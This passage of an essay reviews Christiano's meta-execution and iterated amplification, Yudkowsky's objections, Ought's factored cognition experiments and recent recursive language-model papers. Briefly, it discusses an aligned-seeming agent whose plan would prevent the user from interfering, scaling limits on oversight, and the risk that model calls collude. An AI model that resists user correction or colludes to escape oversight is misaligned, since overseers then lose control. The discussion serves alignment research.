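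Even a clear success for debate would be limited support for meta-execution, because the honest debater has seen the whole picture and knows it shows a cat, whereas no agent in the tree has seen all of it. Checking an explanation piece by piece is easier than coming up with it that way. Players can also mislead the judge without lying about any pixel. In one game, a player presented a dark grey pixel as part of a pupil, and the opponent had to reveal a nearly black pixel next to it to show where the pupil actually was.

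### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

A group of agents could have all the knowledge they need and still produce something none of them wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows only English but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the person inside can't order the food they like in Chinese. Similarly, an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands.

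His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't understand calculus well. Suppose each agent lives for a day and can learn algebra in that time. If a tree of such agents somehow invents the method, none of them can tell whether the system is using it for good or evil. Letting them refuse steps doesn't help, because they don't know which ones to refuse.

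Christiano agrees that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," as he told Dai. In his example, an agent asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the second treats a rough description as final, and the best plan by that standard may include preventing the user from interfering. Christiano would rather have the agent ask what it should do given that the description is its best guess, since the answer may be to check with the user. He admits that good sense won't be enough to avoid such mistakes. The people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause incorrigible behaviour, and he was counting on further theoretical progress to make that possible.

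Christiano's hope rests on a narrower claim than the one Yudkowsky attacks. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and that designers can build a weak agent without them, then combine copies of it into something more capable without introducing new ones. Repeating this would give an argument by induction, in which the first agent is aligned and every round preserves its alignment. Christiano told Dai he hoped for such an argument but said it "isn’t trivial". His own example shows that alignment alone can't be the property each round preserves. Unless he changed how the agents work together, the property would have to be alignment plus something else, which neither he nor Dai could specify.

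An argument that almost works would not be enough for a long chain. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving the property, the property would survive 100 rounds only 37% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight in several levels more carefully. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system at the top is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer. (In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores.) These figures concern the chain of overseers, not how each overseer divides up its work.

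Yudkowsky also doubted that the agents could do much. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Inventing a new optimisation algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so they would first have to find simpler tasks on which their predictions differed.

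## Tests of dividing reasoning, from Ought to language models

Ought was well suited to run the experiment Christiano had in mind, and he sat on its board in 2018. In its factored cognition project, Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems through small contributions from workers who don't know the larger problem. Ought published its taxonomy in March 2018 as technical background for this project and describes it as "mostly a review" of Christiano's work on amplification.

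Meta-execution is one entry in that taxonomy, beside recursion, pointers and reflection, and a system can have any of the others without it. Ought distinguishes meta-execution, in which the group plans a computation beforehand, from reflection, in which the group examines it afterward. Most of the later experiments used recursion or something simpler, so they test assumptions that meta-execution relies on rather than meta-execution itself.

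### What the prototypes could do

Ought built two prototypes within about six months. Mosaic, a web app, let users build trees of questions and answers with pointers. Patchwork, a command-line program, was meant as a foundation for a later version with many users and a lot of automation. Ought lists Patchwork's features as recursion, pointers, caching, lazy evaluation (an answer is worked out only when somebody opens the pointer to it) and a weak form of reflection, but does not list meta-execution. Workers could inspect the tree of questions but couldn't always tell which pointers earlier workers had opened.

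Patchwork also lacks budgets, which are awkward to add because it reuses a worker's step only when exactly the same screen comes up again. If the screen shows the remaining budget, a worker with 9,412 operations left and one with 9,413 see different screens, so the saved step can't be reused. One remedy, which Christiano had used in some of his own implementations, is to round the budget to the nearest power of ten.

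Derek Elkins, who developed Patchwork's successor, Affable, used its question-answering to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. Ought reports that after he had worked through two short expressions by hand, the program could reuse his steps to evaluate all others without him, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. The stored steps are a small working example of Saunders's lookup table. But Elkins already knew the algorithm, which left open whether a group could find one that none of its members knew.

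### Sharing a problem among people

Mosaic's first group experiments used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each workspace, which was a screen showing one question and the sub-questions asked so far.

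A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but doubted that these questions had tested the hardest part of the problem.

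The groups were thus at least six times slower than one person, and meta-execution would add a similar overhead to every choice a participant made. Ought could accept this because it never planned to run the full trees and hoped that machine learning would eventually imitate whole subtrees with little computation. But the overhead made experiments with people very expensive, so Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative. This saves time, but it makes the result depend on somebody's judgement about which parts were easy.

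Ought also concluded that it should limit how much people read rather than how long they have, since a 90-second limit made them frantic. It suggested a limit of 400 characters in and out of each workspace.

A separate project, Relay, did not use a tree. Participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler, each for ten minutes, and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four.

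Several things could explain this poor result. The average puzzle got seven turns, or about 70 minutes of work. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and participants sometimes left bugs for the strangers who took over from them. There was no comparison group of individuals who had the same total time, so nobody can tell how many of the 36 failures came from dividing the work. Relay also let everyone read the whole problem, so it tested only the relay from Ought's taxonomy, without sub-questions or pointers.

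Participants in Relay typically needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible and began preparing the problem for the next person, a skill that meta-execution depends on at every step. This result counts against the idea that capable people will naturally divide a problem well when asked.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a narrower experiment that was easier to score. An Ought employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations as rebuttals.

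Each judge saw one step of the argument, but not the review itself, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It built arguments about 51 reviews, got enough judgements on every step for 49 of them, and collected 2,722 judgements in total.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
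|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last two rows matter most for any scheme that divides work repeatedly, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. Ought acknowledges this and adds that some judges in the last row saw more text than those in the row above. Ought also chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. For the last row, it took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and accepted the step if that estimate was above 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy would have been 55%, about the same as rejecting everything.

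Under a more moderate scoring rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Such mistakes are awkward for meta-execution because a gap in the evidence isn't located in any one piece.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from remarks scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, but the rebuttal was limited to 200. True claims failed for similar reasons. A review may show over two paragraphs that a film is innovative without stating it in any one sentence.

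This is a small-scale example of the lost context that worried Dai. Ought expected larger trees to help, as well as allowing explanations in rebuttals, not just quotations, but had tried neither. The judges also had a generous amount of text to work with. A typical step contained up to 400 characters, or about 70 words of English, nearly twice the amount that already looked unsafe under Christiano's guesses about attacks. The people who built the arguments had read the reviews, so even a much better score would have shown only that a group can check an argument in pieces, not that it can come up with one.

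### What a model would have to learn

Iterated amplification also needs a model that can learn what the group does. Christiano doesn't mind if the full tree is absurdly large, since nobody will run all of it, but he requires that learning all the subtasks not be much harder than learning the original task.

Dai proposed a task that seems to break this condition: predicting some property of a molecule. An ordinary neural network might learn to do this from measurements of other molecules. If the people in the tree know quantum mechanics, they would divide the task into the steps of a simulation, and the model would have to learn all those steps. If they don't, they would have to invent quantum mechanics first. Either way, the model has to learn something much harder than the prediction.

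Christiano replied that the tree should find whatever structure lets the ordinary network make its prediction, and doesn't have to do quantum mechanics. That structure may be an opaque rule of thumb that happens to work. The designers would then need a separate argument that using it is safe.

Dai asked why anyone should look for this rule inside meta-execution when the overseer could train an ordinary network on the measurements, inspect it as thoroughly as possible, and make it available as a tool in the next round. Christiano agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't do this work in two places and could end up resembling Dai's version, though he expected a more natural way to combine the two. He still thought amplification would have to reproduce or verify most of the network's implicit reasoning, because otherwise nobody could oversee it.

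That is a substantial concession, because meta-execution was attractive partly because people would endorse each step, and nobody can endorse what happens inside an opaque rule. Searching for trees of questions that merely perform well doesn't avoid the difficulty. Christiano called such a search "scary business", since it brings back the usual problems of machine learning.

Saunders suggested a more controlled way for the tree to learn. Suppose the system breaks a vase because no agent knew that vases are breakable. A second process could review the decision, work out which missing fact would have changed it, and add that fact to a database. This resembles training a neural network by tracing an error backwards through it. Dai doubted that agents who each understand only a fragment could find the responsible part of an enormous tree. Christiano didn't expect to use this method. He would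 add the bad experience to the system's records and rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from them, but he wasn't sure what that mechanism should look like.

Researchers have since begun to study recursion as something a model can learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model can open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it and return only the answer. At each step, it reads only its current context, much like an agent in Christiano's tree. If a model can learn such steps in one domain and use them in another, as the title suggests, Christiano's condition is easier to meet for tasks that have steps in common. The molecule is a harder case, because the easy way to learn the prediction may not have any steps a person would recognise.

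### Replacing the workers with language models

By September 2022, language models had taken over the workers' role in Ought's tools. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page lists the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for writing and debugging programs made of many language-model calls, and the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on such programs. Models suit the scheme better than people in one way, because a program can restart a model from exactly the same text any number of times, whereas Ought had to treat different workers as if they were the same person.

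Language models also change what the experiments test. A model can already do many of the subtasks, so researchers don't have to train it on human answers to each one. But it learned these skills from whole texts, and it isn't the carefully checked weak agent that Christiano wanted to start from.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses something very close to Christiano's pointers. A program stores a long prompt as a variable and gives the model only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, split it and call other models on the pieces. It can also store their answers in variables without reading them in full.

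The experiments with GPT-5 make it possible to separate the benefit of the pointers from the benefit of the extra calls. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to answer a question from 1,000 documents, which amount to between 6 and 11 million tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5 can read 272,000 at once. OOLONG requires it to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs to do something similar for nearly every pair of entries. The numbers are scores out of 100:

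| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the prompt directly | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the task is to find something in a pile of documents, keeping the prompt in a variable provides nearly all of the benefit. The extra calls help when the answer depends on almost every line. They can also lower scores. A different model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66 on questions about computer code without extra calls, but 44 with three levels of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depth to coding errors that spread through the calls.

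They also tried long reasoning problems, where the model had to find its own way of dividing the work. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37% of the chess problems, and the recursive version solved 93%. But on mathematics, recursion lowered the score from 26% to under 6%, and the score rose to 32% only when the prompt included hints about how to divide the problems. This fits Ought's view from 2018 that the hard part is coming up with the right program.

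The paper cites work Christiano co-wrote on summarising books, but not his posts on amplification. Its system resembles meta-execution only in its use of pointers. One model reads the question and decides what to do, its variables can change, and a call to another model can contain about 500,000 characters. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, not resistance to harmful inputs, and they describe guardrails for such systems as underexplored.

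### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests much smaller steps on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

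In their system, each call makes a single move. The model sees the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability

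1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, about the rate they observed for short answers, the system would make around 1,000 mistakes without voting. Its chance of finishing without any mistakes would be 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. They used a lead of three and a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system made no mistakes.

This largely answers the worry that many small steps must add up to many mistakes. In the earlier million-element list example, voting with a lead of two would reduce the expected mistakes from about 500 to 0.05, as long as repeated calls don't tend to fail together.

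Copies of a model sometimes make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found a few positions where the model was much less reliable than usual, for no apparent reason, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or had the wrong format. Christiano's distinction between bad luck and an attack applies here, because voting can correct an unlucky error, but when an input leads most copies to the same wrong answer, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

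They also gave the model the strategy in advance, because they were testing whether it could carry out a plan rather than find one. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, they used other calls to the model to propose ways to split up the problem and to vote on them, with promising results.

The paper doesn't cite Christiano, but it makes a similar argument for safety. If each call is given little information and one narrow task, people can audit and contain it more easily, and the calls have less opportunity to collude. The experiment doesn't test these claims, and its disk puzzle gives a model little reason to misbehave.

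### Dividing the decision about how to divide

DOLORES, the agent in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), is the closest recent counterpart to Christiano's level of indirection. Planning how to divide a task can be too much for one call, so DOLORES divides the planning as well. It writes a short program that may leave parts of the plan open, and passes those parts to further calls. For example, to count the tie-breaks in a list of volleyball scores, it may use another call to work out what a tie-break looks like in the list.

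DOLORES beat four other agent designs in 11 of 12 comparisons, on tasks such as answering questions that require facts from several documents. Its scores averaged 24.8% higher than the best competitor's. It used 12.9 times as many tokens, but each call involved much less reasoning. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage. When the best competitors used a similar number of tokens to answer repeatedly and vote, their scores changed by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

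Like the other two experiments, this one tests only capability, and the paper doesn't cite Christiano. The researchers had written five to ten examples of good decompositions for each set of tasks, and without them the scores fell by 70% on average. Replacing the examples with general instructions for dividing a task gave even lower scores than providing neither. These results are somewhat discouraging for meta-execution, because its agents would start from a general question about what an agent should do and have to work out most of the decomposition themselves. The researchers ran this test only on a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so stronger models may need fewer examples. But GPT-5.2 also needed hints before dividing the mathematics problems helped.
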